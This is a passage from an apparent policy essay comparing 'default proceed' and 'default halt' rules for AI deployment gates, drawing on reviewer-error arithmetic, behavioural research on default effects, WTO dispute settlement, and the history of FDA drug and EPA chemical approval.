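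All these figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent, and they are very sensitive to that assumption. Suppose one dangerous model in ten has a flaw that none of the five reviewers can see, but each reviewer still detects 70% of dangerous models overall. With everyone answering, about 10% of dangerous models pass, compared with 0.24% before. Adding a sixth reviewer with the same blind spot would hardly help. If all five read the same test report and reach the same conclusion, they are no better than one reviewer, and 30% pass. Once a gate has several reviewers, giving them different methods and different evidence therefore helps more than adding more reviewers.

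When reviewers tend to be silent together, more dangerous models pass under the objection rule and more safe models pass under the approval rule. Suppose that all five reviewers are silent 40% of the time, perhaps because the developer sent the notice late or during a holiday, and that all five answer otherwise. Under the objection rule, 40% of dangerous models pass, six times as many as when reviewers are silent independently. Under the approval rule, only 0.15% of dangerous models pass, and the share of safe models that pass rises from 4.6% to 35%. An objection rule is therefore least reliable where one event can silence every reviewer, and the developer often controls that event because it sends the notice.

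### A change of default in trade disputes

Governments have changed a rule of this kind in international trade law. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on world trade before 1995, expert panels ruled on disputes between governments. A ruling took effect only if the member governments adopted the panel's report by consensus. According to *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* (2012), any dissatisfied party, including the loser, could therefore block a report. *Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* explains that setting up a panel also required a consensus.

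The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced this system in 1995, reversed the rule that one objection could stop a report. It adopts a report unless there is a consensus against doing so. Consensus means that no member at the meeting formally objects, so silence did not count as an objection under either rule. Under the WTO rule, any one government that wants the report, including the one that won, can ensure its adoption by objecting to its rejection.

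Adoption became almost automatic, but governments had adopted most panel reports even when the losing side could veto them. Rubini (2021) puts the share adopted under GATT at 80%. Governments that expected to bring their own cases probably had a reason to accept rulings against them. The adoption rate may understate the veto's effect, since a government that foresaw a veto could settle on poor terms or not bring the case at all.

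The WTO changed other rules along with the default. It introduced time limits and, in return for giving up their veto, governments gained the right to appeal a loss to a standing Appellate Body. Governments also limited their commitment by scheduling a review after four years, as Hudec notes in *New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*. Members brought more than 300 disputes between January 1995 and October 2003, according to the WTO's *Solución de controversias*. This suggests that they found the new system useful, but nobody can tell how much of that was due to the adoption rule.

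The veto later returned in the appointment of Appellate Body judges. The WTO still made most decisions by consensus, and *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) warned that members could be unable to pass new rules when they disagreed with a ruling. A government that disliked the Appellate Body's decisions could no longer block its reports and had little prospect of changing the law, but it could still block appointments. The United States did so, complaining that rulings unfairly favoured developing countries such as China, according to Space War's *WTO chief urges US to avoid paralysing trade system* (2018), an AFP report. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019. In 2026 the United States blocked the start of the selection process for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

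WTO members can't adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can now leave the case unresolved by appealing to a body with no judges. Governments still ask for panels, and in November 2026 members considered Brazil's request for one on American import duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). But the near-automatic adoption that negotiators won in 1995 now holds only if the loser doesn't appeal. An AI gate has the same weakness if the company appoints its own reviewers. Under an objection rule, the company can get its models through by leaving the seats empty, while under an approval rule, anyone who can block an appointment can stop every model.

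## Do people override defaults?

The default can influence how reviewers decide even when every reviewer's seat is filled. The calculations for five reviewers treated each answer as a judgment about the model, but people's answers also depend on how the choice is presented. A default effect occurs when people choose an option more often because it will apply if they do nothing. Status quo bias is a preference for the existing state of affairs or an earlier choice. Omission bias is a tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to equal or smaller harm caused by action.

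The default effect and status quo bias usually favour the same option, but they can conflict at a deployment gate. If a model will go on sale on Thursday unless someone objects, a reviewer who does nothing accepts the default and lets the status quo change. If these effects are strong, the default will influence reviewers who have read the evidence and formed an opinion, as well as cases where nobody replies.

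### Experiments with hypothetical choices

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. The students played managers, investors or officials choosing among a few options. Some read a version in which every option was new, and others read a version that described one option as the existing arrangement. In a question about two college jobs, 26% chose a certain job on the West Coast when both were new offers, but 79% chose it when the question said they already held it.

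Most of the differences were smaller. Across all the questions, if a share n of students chose an option in the neutral version, about 0.17 + 0.83n chose it when it was the status quo, and about 0.83n chose it when another option was the status quo. Two equally popular options would split 59% to 41% in favour of the status quo. But an option with 90% support in the neutral version would still get about 75% when another option was the status quo, so people with a clear preference mostly follow it.

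Suppose the label influenced safety reviewers as much as it did these students. For the five reviewers in the earlier example, any of whom could block a release, the formula then gives these results:

| How reviewers see the choice | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.24% | 59% |
| Holding is the status quo | 0.1% | 23% |
| Release is the status quo | 1.3% | 65% |

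Reviewers who regard release as the status quo pass about 13 times as many dangerous models as those who regard holding as the status quo, but they also pass nearly three times as many safe ones. If 2% of models are dangerous, regarding release as the status quo gives the better overall result unless L is above about 1,700, because a rule that lets any reviewer block a release is already strict. These figures are only an illustration, since the students answered an unpaid questionnaire in class and the formula is a rough average.

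The basic finding has held up fairly well. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 American participants recruited online. They found strong support for the bias in questions about budgets, investments and college jobs, but not in one about the colour of a car.

The standard experiments on omission bias concern vaccines. Ritov, Baron and Sunstein (2012), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, report that people were reluctant to vaccinate an imaginary child when the vaccine could kill, even if the disease was much more likely to. In one version, the child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic, and a vaccine would prevent the flu. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine risk below 10 in 10,000. Most people set a limit well below 9 in 10,000,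 and the reluctant ones would accept about 5 on average. A reviewer with the same bias might refuse to release a model that would cause six deaths and prevent ten.

Researchers disagree about how general this is. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute that the vaccine studies show omission bias. Even Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, found a case where people preferred action. Without knowing the outcome, people thought it better to change a production process than to leave it alone. They reversed this judgment if they learned that the rejected option would have turned out better. People may therefore prefer action in settings where they expect a manager to act, which could include a company that launches a new model every few months.

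### Why people keep the default

The simplest explanation for why people keep defaults is that changing them takes effort. The economist Choukhmane found that an opt-out cost of about $250 would explain why workers keep the pension contributions their employer has chosen. At a deployment gate, whoever wants to change the default outcome has to make the effort. Under a default proceed, that may be a reviewer who has to write up an objection overnight.

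People also take a default as advice. Madrian and Shea (2001) concluded in *The Power of Suggestion* that employees kept the default in a company pension plan partly because they saw it as a recommendation. A reviewer may likewise read a launch date as a sign that senior colleagues are satisfied with the model.

Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, and what counts as a loss depends on where people start. Xiao and colleagues describe a study of car insurance in two American states. In Pennsylvania, where drivers started with a full right to sue after an accident, 75% kept it rather than give it up for a cheaper policy. In New Jersey, where drivers started with a limited right, only 20% would pay more for the full one.

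People tend to blame others more for harmful acts than for harmful omissions, and to regret their own acts more. In one experiment, 33 people compared two endings to a story in which a man either caused harm by acting or let it happen. Ten thought he behaved worse when he acted and none thought the reverse, but most (23) saw no difference.

The explanations call for different remedies. A company could make objecting as easy as clicking a button, but this would not help a reviewer who thinks the chief executive has already decided. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist article by researchers who had compared many default studies, reports only partial support for the idea that defaults work better when they combine ease, endorsement and a sense of ownership.

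Keeping a default can also be reasonable. A reviewer who knows little about a model may do well to trust a default that better-informed people chose. But this makes sense only if those people had considered the evidence, and people who set a launch date months before the tests could not have considered the results.

### Organ donors and pension savers

*Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) reports an online experiment about organ donation. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to be donors. When they had to opt out, 82% remained donors, and when they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. The result without a default suggests that the opt-in rule lowered consent much more than the opt-out rule raised it. In the European countries the paper compared, consent rates ranged from about 4% to 28% under opt-in rules and from 86% to nearly 100% under opt-out rules.

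People who count as consenting do not always become donors. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) examines the results of the opt-out laws that England and the Netherlands adopted in 2020. English law presumes that most adults consent unless they have objected, but nurses still ask the family. In recent years, families have refused in more than half of the cases that relied on presumed consent. Across all cases in which nurses approached a family, the consent rate fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. A government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the law probably didn't cause this decline. Public opinion of the health service worsened over the same period.

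The Dutch law registered everyone who did not reply as having no objection, and many people responded by objecting. Among potential donors in intensive care whose registration status staff had confirmed, including those with no entry, the share who had refused rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025. The overall consent rate stayed at about 35%.

A new default can also change behaviour that it doesn't cover. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. Donations from people who had died rose by 7% on average, which could have been chance, while the number of living donors fell by 29%. The paper's surveys and experiments suggest that people under an opt-out rule are more likely to think there are already enough organs. The fall in living donors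 was statistically clear only in the three countries that switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting hospitals, so its size is uncertain. If something similar happens at AI companies, staff who trust a strict gate may put less effort into monitoring models after release.

Madrian and Shea compared employees hired before and after a company began enrolling new staff in its pension plan automatically. Automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new employees, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*, and many of them kept the default contribution and investment fund, which few earlier employees had chosen. Choi, Laibson and colleagues found in *For Better or for Worse* (2001) that half of the participants under automatic enrolment still had both defaults after three years. On average, the low default contribution and cautious default fund roughly cancelled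 out the gain from higher participation.

Later work found a smaller effect on long-run saving. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early research might have done, gave an average increase in saving of 2.6% of income. Including later years reduced the figure to 0.6%, because employees without automatic enrolment gradually caught up, many people left before they had earned the employer's full contribution, and people who left withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts.

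Many employees also overrode the default increases. In a larger group of 21 plans, 43% accepted the increase on the first scheduled date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Acceptance was higher, at 60% to 63%, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard.

A default therefore seems to affect an immediate choice more than the eventual outcome, because people get further chances to change it. At an AI gate, those chances depend on which default is used. If the default is to hold the model, the launch team can ask again every week, much as a saver can change a contribution. If the default is to release it, the reviewer has until noon on Thursday to object, and a later objection can't undo what people have already done with the model. So the weakening that Choi and colleagues observed is more likely to undermine a default halt than a default proceed.

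### The average size of default effects

In 2019 Jachimowicz and co-authors combined 58 studies of defaults, covering 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.83. By a common conversion, this would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 77%. But White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, notes that chance could not explain 98% of the variation between the studies, and that many of the studies found no effect or a negative one.

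Averages like this can also be too high because researchers are more likely to publish successful experiments. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a large collection of studies on nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding options or significantly changing incentives. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04 overall, and from 0.58 to 0.12 for the group of nudges that includes defaults. The plausible range for that group, zero to 0.43, is too wide to establish whether its average effect is negligible or moderate. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a different correction and also found an average near zero.

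Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that these corrections depend on an assumption about unpublished studies. Of the observed effects, 91% were positive. Both corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a curve centred near zero implies that many negative results are missing. The same data would also fit if most nudges had small benefits and a few had large ones. Using a method without that assumption, Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37 among positive results, with a range of 0.14 to 0.60. This is a good reason to doubt that all nudges are useless, but because the estimate leaves out negative results, it does not show how well a new nudge would work.

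Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that averaging such different studies is meaningless, with or without a correction. This seems right for deployment gates, because an average that includes studies of cafeteria portions and tax letters is little help in predicting whether a reviewer will stop a launch.

Results from government programmes do not settle the matter either. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) found that nudges in trials published in academic journals raised the share of people taking the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in trials by two American government nudge teams. The comparison excluded default changes, which DellaVigna and Linos expected to have larger effects than the letters and reminders those teams mostly used. The pension studies are better evidence about defaults on a large scale, and they found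 large immediate effects.

### Experts, committees and high stakes

The people in these studies were mostly students, online volunteers, employees and patients' families. Education alone does not seem to protect people from status quo bias, since Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found it in Harvard employees' choices of health insurance and in university teachers' retirement investments. But a safety reviewer would be doing the job they trained for, unlike a professor choosing a pension fund.

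High stakes do not consistently lead people to override defaults. Pensions involve a lot of money, yet many people keep the default for years. Bereaved families in England also face high stakes, but they often reject the presumption that their relative wanted to donate organs. One difference is that a nurse asks the family a direct question and waits for the answer, while nobody makes savers reconsider. If that explains the results, a gate's designer can weaken the default by having someone ask each reviewer for a decision in person.

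The default can also matter very little when the choice is simple. In a laboratory study, *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* (2017), people could take most of the money for themselves or accept an equal split. In one version, the default took effect unless participants acted, and 46.7% initially made the selfish choice when it was the default, compared with 47.4% when the equal split was. In another version, participants had to actively choose either option, and the figures were 43.8% and 36.2%, a difference that could have been due to chance. These participants understood both options and probably knew which they wanted, whereas a reviewer with an inconclusive biology trial is much less certain.

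None of these experiments tested a committee or a professional safety reviewer deciding whether to release an AI model. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected organisations and groups to add to the pressure to keep things as they are, but their questionnaire did not test this. Expertise could make reviewers more or less likely to keep the default. An expert needs less effort to understand the evidence and has less reason to treat a launch date as a recommendation to launch, but may also risk their reputation by raising an objection that turns out to be wrong.

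An AI company could measure how defaults affect its own reviewers. It could give the same evidence to two randomly chosen groups, telling one that the model will be held unless they approve it and the other that it will be released unless they object. The difference between the groups' decisions would be the default effect. The test should include some models that the company knows are dangerous, so that it can also see which group makes better decisions.

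### Which option is the status quo at an AI gate

Before release, nobody outside the company is using the model, so holding it preserves the status quo. Releasing it requires someone to act, and a reviewer who signs the approval may expect more blame for a disaster than one who never replied. Status quo bias and omission bias then both favour a default halt.

Once the company announces a launch date, staff start to treat the launch as settled, customers make plans, and a delay feels like a loss. A reviewer who asks for a delay is then seen as interfering, and may take the blame for lost sales even if the objection was justified. Something similar can happen without a public date, as when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in 2025 even though some of its expert testers had misgivings.

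Another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments shows how an earlier decision can become the status quo. Students playing airline managers chose a small or large fleet for one year, then chose again for the next year after receiving a different economic forecast. They could change fleets at no cost. Under the bad forecast, 43% of the students who received it first chose the large fleet, compared with 57% of those who had received a good forecast first. The groups had only 23 and 28 students, so the exact difference is unreliable, but a launch team that set a date when early tests looked good could easily stick to it in the same way.

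The company can reduce this problem by deciding whether to release before it sets a date. If it needs a provisional date for planning, it can keep that date from customers and tell reviewers that it chose the date without using any safety evidence.

### Written and working defaults

A company's written default is the rule in its policy, while its working default is what happens if everyone does whatever is easiest at the time. The two differ in English organ donation, where the law presumes consent but the nurse needs an answer from the family. The working default can be more dangerous than the written one, as on the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers who advised waiting had to prove the flight was unsafe.

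Suppose the invented company requires the head of safety to approve every release. The launch team books advertising for Thursday, promises the model to customers and schedules an automatic release for noon. The policy is still default halt, but if the head of safety does not reply, someone has to cancel the advertising, call the customers and stop the automatic release. A tired manager may instead treat the silence as approval.

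Forms can have the same effect. If "no outstanding concerns" is already ticked on the approval form and reviewers are asked for reasons only when they remove the tick, they approve the model by not objecting. A form with two empty boxes, where reviewers are asked for reasons either way, doesn't favour either answer.

The chair of a meeting can change the default with one sentence. If the policy requires five reviewers to approve a model, but the chair asks "Any objections to Thursday?" and records silence as approval, the company is using an objection rule. If reviewers often fail to answer, as in the earlier example, this change greatly increases the number of dangerous models that get through. Putting the question last on the agenda makes silence more likely, because people want to leave. A fixed deadline can also hurry a decision, and approvals at the US Food and Drug Administration tend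 to cluster just before its deadlines.

A written default proceed can also become a default halt in practice. The policy may allow a launch when nobody objects, but the engineer who publishes the model may refuse to release it without an email from the head of safety. This informal check can prevent a false release, but it can also delay a safe model for weeks if nobody realises the engineer is waiting.

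People often create these working defaults without intending to. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) describes an experiment in which one player wanted another to choose a particular option and could set the default. The players setting the default often underestimated how much it would help them. Someone who writes a meeting agenda is even less likely to think about this effect, since an agenda doesn't look like a safety rule.

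A company can find its working default by asking what would happen if every reviewer were ill on the day of the launch. It can also check its records for how often reviewers have objected. A reviewer who wrongly objects to 10% of safe models would have only about a 0.5% chance of raising no objections in 50 launches, even if every model were safe. If the records show 50 launches and no objections, the company should find out whether the reviewers are deciding to approve launches or merely failing to stop them.

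## Drug and chemical laws that have used both defaults

From 1938 to 1962, a new medicine could go on sale in the United States if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time. Congress ended that rule in 1962 and a similar one for industrial chemicals in 2016. In both cases, professional reviewers were judging valuable products, a situation the experiments on defaults did not test. But Congress changed other rules at the same time, so the defaults alone can't explain what followed.

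### From automatic approval to prior approval

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep infections. The company's staff had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI that draws on this history, reports that the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover what was left.

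Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required a company to submit an application to the FDA with evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the application took effect automatically and the company could release the drug.

In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular abroad. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had just joined the agency and had reviewed only one other application. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes her recalling that her supervisors expected no problems with a sleeping pill.

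Kelsey told the company that its application was incomplete, which she could do without showing that thalidomide was dangerous. Each time the company sent more material, a new 60-day period began. After reading a British report of nerve damage, she asked for evidence about that too. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

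Under a default proceed, Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market only by repeatedly answering in time and resisting a company that was pressing for approval. If she had missed one deadline, or accepted her supervisors' view that the case was easy, the drug could have gone on sale. She could also send back incomplete applications, which gave her something close to a default halt. An AI reviewer who can object to a model but can't send back an inadequate report has less power than she had.

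Requiring approval before sale did not protect every patient, because drug companies routinely sent doctors unapproved medicines to try out. *Certified Safe* reports that thalidomide caused 17 abnormal births in the United States. A company can likewise keep an AI model from the public while giving it to staff and business partners.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 replaced automatic approval with a requirement that the FDA affirmatively approve each new drug. The agency had 180 days to evaluate an application. The company also had to show that the drug worked, using well-controlled studies in people. This requirement was much more demanding than the 1938 law's, and it would have slowed new drugs even if Congress had kept automatic approval.

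### Three rules in one agency

The FDA still uses both defaults. A company that wants to test a new drug in people for the first time files an application and may begin after 30 days unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". But the drug can't go on sale until the FDA approves it. A company can generally sell a dietary supplement, such as a vitamin or a herbal extract, until the FDA shows a problem.

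| Product or stage | If the FDA says nothing | What lets the FDA stop it |
|---|---|---|
| First human trial | The trial may start after 30 days | Unreasonable risk, or too little information to judge the risk |
| New drug | It stays off the market | Too little evidence that it is safe and effective |
| Dietary supplement | It generally stays on sale | Evidence that it is unsafe or breaks another rule |

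The trial rule is stricter than its default suggests. The company may proceed if the FDA does not respond, but a reviewer who finds too little information in the file can stop the trial without proving danger. An ethics board must also approve the study, so the FDA's default proceed is combined with a default halt at the board.

Regulators have good reasons to treat a trial more leniently than a sale. A first trial usually exposes a small number of volunteers who know the drug is experimental, and doctors watch them closely. The FDA can also stop the trial later. Above all, nobody can learn how the drug affects people without giving it to some of them. After approval, thousands or millions of people may take the drug with much less supervision, and the company has less reason to pay for another large study.

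The rule for supplements is harder to justify by the size of the risk. A 1994 law treats them much like food, and in court the government has to prove that a supplement is unsafe. The FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a stimulant in weight-loss products, in 1997 but did not ban it until 2004. A seller can also choose the easier gate by wording its claims carefully, because the same plant extract counts as a drug if the seller says it treats a disease. If an AI rule applied only to models sold for certain purposes, developers could avoid it in the same way.

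Prior approval can also miss dangers. In May 2016, decades after the first fluoroquinolone antibiotics went on sale, the FDA announced that the drugs' side effects generally outweighed the benefits for patients with some common infections who had other treatment options. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians, cites the case as a reason for better monitoring after approval and calls the reporting system for side effects underdeveloped.

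The FDA has also sped up approval for some drugs while keeping its default halt. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that over half of approved products used at least one special designation or expedited pathway. Since 1992, more than one in ten approvals have relied on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a shrinking tumour that may predict a longer life. This evidence arrives sooner but predicts the outcome less reliably. Tests of AI models rely on proxies for a similar reason.

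### The reversal for new chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required manufacturers to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before producing a new chemical. *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, by Toxic-Free Future, a group that campaigns against toxic products, explains that manufacturers did not have to supply a minimum set of health data. If the EPA took no action within 90 days, production could start.

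The EPA did use its power to object. Of the 40,151 standard notices it received from 1979 to June 2016, 1,729 led to consent orders, which restrict how a company makes or uses a chemical. Companies withdrew another 2,082 when the agency was about to act, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. In about 80% of cases, the agency dropped the chemical from review and let it go to market. It often did so because the chemical looked safe enough, but outsiders could not tell these cases from ones where it had too little evidence to object.

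About 85% of notices came without health data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that companies generally did not test new chemicals voluntarily, as the earlier comparison of incentives would predict when an agency's silence allows release. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) concluded that the reviews gave only "limited assurance" of finding risks before a chemical went into use. Without test data, EPA staff predicted a chemical's toxicity from similar molecules. A senior official defended this method as cautious because it tended to flag chemicals that later proved safe. But GAO noted a year later that the predictions were not always accurate, and that a company's production and uses could change substantially after the review.

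In 2016 Congress amended the law. EPA (2016) described the change as a new duty to make an affirmative determination on each chemical before it could enter the market. The 90-day deadline remained, but missing it no longer released the chemical. The EPA's figures for the two periods are as follows:

| | 1979 to June 2016 | June 2016 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| After 90 days of silence | Production may start | The chemical stays off the market |
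| Share receiving a formal finding | About 20% | All that complete review |
| Restricted by an order | 4% | 44% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 5% | 21% |

Restrictions became far more common, though the comparison is rough. The earlier percentages are shares of standard notices received, while the later ones are shares of all completed cases and count companies' withdrawals for any reason. The EPA also restricted about another 4% of the early chemicals through rules on new uses.

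Outright refusal remained rare. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* lists 2,267 completed cases. The agency allowed 777 chemicals without restrictions and 1,001 with them, and it blocked 23, at least until the company produced more evidence. An appeals court later overturned nine of those 23 decisions. Under the amended law, when the agency formally finds that it has insufficient information, it issues an order that limits the chemical's use or requires tests first. This gives the agency options between unrestricted release and a complete halt when the evidence is inconclusive.

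The same default produced very different results from year to year. The EPA allowed 267 chemicals without restrictions and 79 with them in fiscal 2019, but 20 without and 86 with in 2023. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 2019) objected that the agency had cleared more than 60 chemicals unconditionally although it could foresee other uses that might need control. The EPA had instead proposed rules requiring companies to notify it before starting those uses. The rule on what the agency's silence meant had not changed, so whether this approach was adequate depended on what the reviewer had to consider and how much evidence was enough.

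### The backlog and the argument over it

Making a finding on every chemical increased the EPA's workload about fivefold. The agency also restarted 337 reviews already under way, according to the industry's account in the American Chemistry Council's *Tracking Progress Premanufacture Notices*. EDF (2017) reported that the backlog then fell from 300 to below 150 in the first half of 2017, and argued that the agency was making enormous progress.

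The progress did not last. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically made its decision within 90 days less than 10% of the time. By April 2025, 427 notices were pending, though for 136 of them the EPA was waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) reports 453 pending notices on May 28, 2026, of which 416 were past the deadline and 307 had been pending for more than a year.

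GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers, and 16 said they had experienced delays. Eleven described damage to customer relations, and ten described financial effects. Six said that delay helped existing chemicals compete with new ones, which also matters for safety because an older chemical may be more harmful than its replacement. GAO did not independently check the companies' accounts, and its sample was too small to represent the whole industry.

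Companies also filed fewer standard notices, with 589 in fiscal 2015 and 167 in fiscal 2024. The industry association attributes the initial fall to the new law and uncertainty about how long reviews would take. Higher fees may also have contributed, and some companies may have dropped chemicals they expected the EPA to restrict. The public loses when uncertainty or fees deter companies and may gain when expected restrictions do, but the number of notices doesn't distinguish these effects.

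Under the old law, the EPA lost its chance to act before production if its review was late, whereas delays under the new law mainly hurt the manufacturer. A House discussion draft from January 2026 would require the EPA administrator to personally issue a statement for every overdue review, which would put some of the pressure back on the agency without allowing production to start.

Other parts of the draft would weaken the review. Bergeson and Schmit (2026), in *House Releases Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize TSCA*, explain that the EPA would consider only the uses the manufacturer identified, and would have to find an unreasonable risk "more likely than not" before acting on it. The EPA could also choose whether to issue orders to control a risk. A chemical would still stay off the market if the EPA made no decision, but evidence that is now enough to restrict a chemical could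 become insufficient.

Woodruff (2026), a health scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, told the House committee that the changes would significantly weaken the law. Toxic-Free Future and other health and environmental groups published a letter in which more than 225 organisations opposed the draft. The chairman of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) said at a hearing on a narrower proposal that the aim was to improve new chemical reviews through targeted reforms.

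Health groups think the present system can also be too lenient. In August 2026 two groups sued over approvals of new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). In September Congress temporarily extended the EPA's power to collect the fees that help pay for reviews (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*).

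The figures show that the change made review slower and controls more common, but not whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, because the illnesses that the restrictions prevented are harder to count than the restrictions and delays.

### What deadlines do to approvals

A deadline can affect reviewers even when missing it does not release the product. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its reviews. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals clustered just before the target dates, and that drugs approved then were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

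FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study contained data errors and that their own analysis did not support its conclusion. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the data and said the association remained. A review of research on FDA decisions, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, still says the finding suggests a link between deadlines and the quality of decisions.

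Hurried reviewers may miss problems or accept weak answers. But difficult drugs may also take longer to review, so more of them would be approved close to the deadline even if nobody hurried. The study gives a reason to monitor products approved just before the deadline more closely, but it doesn't establish how many safety problems the deadlines caused.

The review also found that the FDA usually follows its outside advisory committees, and that when it disagrees with them, it is usually more cautious. This fits the argument that officials who will be blamed for a bad approval become too strict, but the officials may also have recognized that the committee gave some evidence too little weight.

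### Error rates and the cost of delay

Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked whether that limit makes sense for every disease. They used data on the burden of disease in the United States to estimate the harm to patients from an ineffective drug and from missing an effective one, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm. A developer could choose the release threshold for an AI model in a similar way.

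Suppose companies test 100 effective drugs and 100 ineffective ones, in trials large enough to detect 80% of the effective drugs at the 2.5% limit. The FDA would approve about 80 effective drugs and two or three ineffective ones. If it raised the limit to 25%, it would approve about 98 effective drugs and 25 ineffective ones from the same trials. The looser limit is better if missing an effective drug is more than about 1.2 times as bad as approving an ineffective one.

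For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few good treatments, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) gave a best limit of 1.2% in an earlier version of the paper. A single standard can therefore be far too strict for one disease and too lenient for another.

An article published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, argues that these estimates still understate the harm from caution, because the model takes the supply of new drugs as fixed. If larger trials cost more, companies will develop fewer drugs. But a looser standard could also lead companies to test worse drugs, as well as allowing more of the existing ones to be approved. Tetenov calculated that a limit of about 15% would deter companies from testing drugs they know to be ineffective, at least for an average late-stage trial,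 and a limit near 25% is well above that.

Other researchers have tried to estimate how much delay harms patients. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had greatly slowed the introduction of new drugs without measurably improving safety, leaving consumers worse off overall. A year later William Wardell described a "drug lag", in which American patients waited years for drugs already available elsewhere. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an opinion article, relies on both findings to argue that regulatory delay kills people.

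The lag did real harm, but the default was not necessarily its only cause, because the 1962 law also required proof that drugs worked. Whether the default did more good than harm also depends on how often disasters like thalidomide would have occurred without it, which is hard to estimate from a few years of data. Even Kelsey's delay might have led to deaths if thalidomide's makers had been right about the drug, which they promoted as much safer in an overdose than the barbiturates people were taking.

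### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine approval regulation for AI, under which a company must run required experiments and obtain a government licence before it can sell a product. They conclude that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI poorly, but that better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could make approval more workable.

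AI models are harder to define than drugs. A drug is usually a known substance at a stated dose that the company tests for a particular disease. But a developer may change a model every few weeks, and customers may connect it to tools the reviewer never saw. The same model can also help both a doctor and a criminal, so a regulator can't choose one error rate for it as easily as Isakov and colleagues did for pancreatic cancer.

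Carpenter and Ezell also point to uncertainty so deep that nobody can assign useful probabilities to the possible harms. A drug trial can measure how often patients recover or fall ill. An AI developer can measure whether a model helps novices with laboratory tasks, but can't run a trial to see how often release leads to an epidemic.

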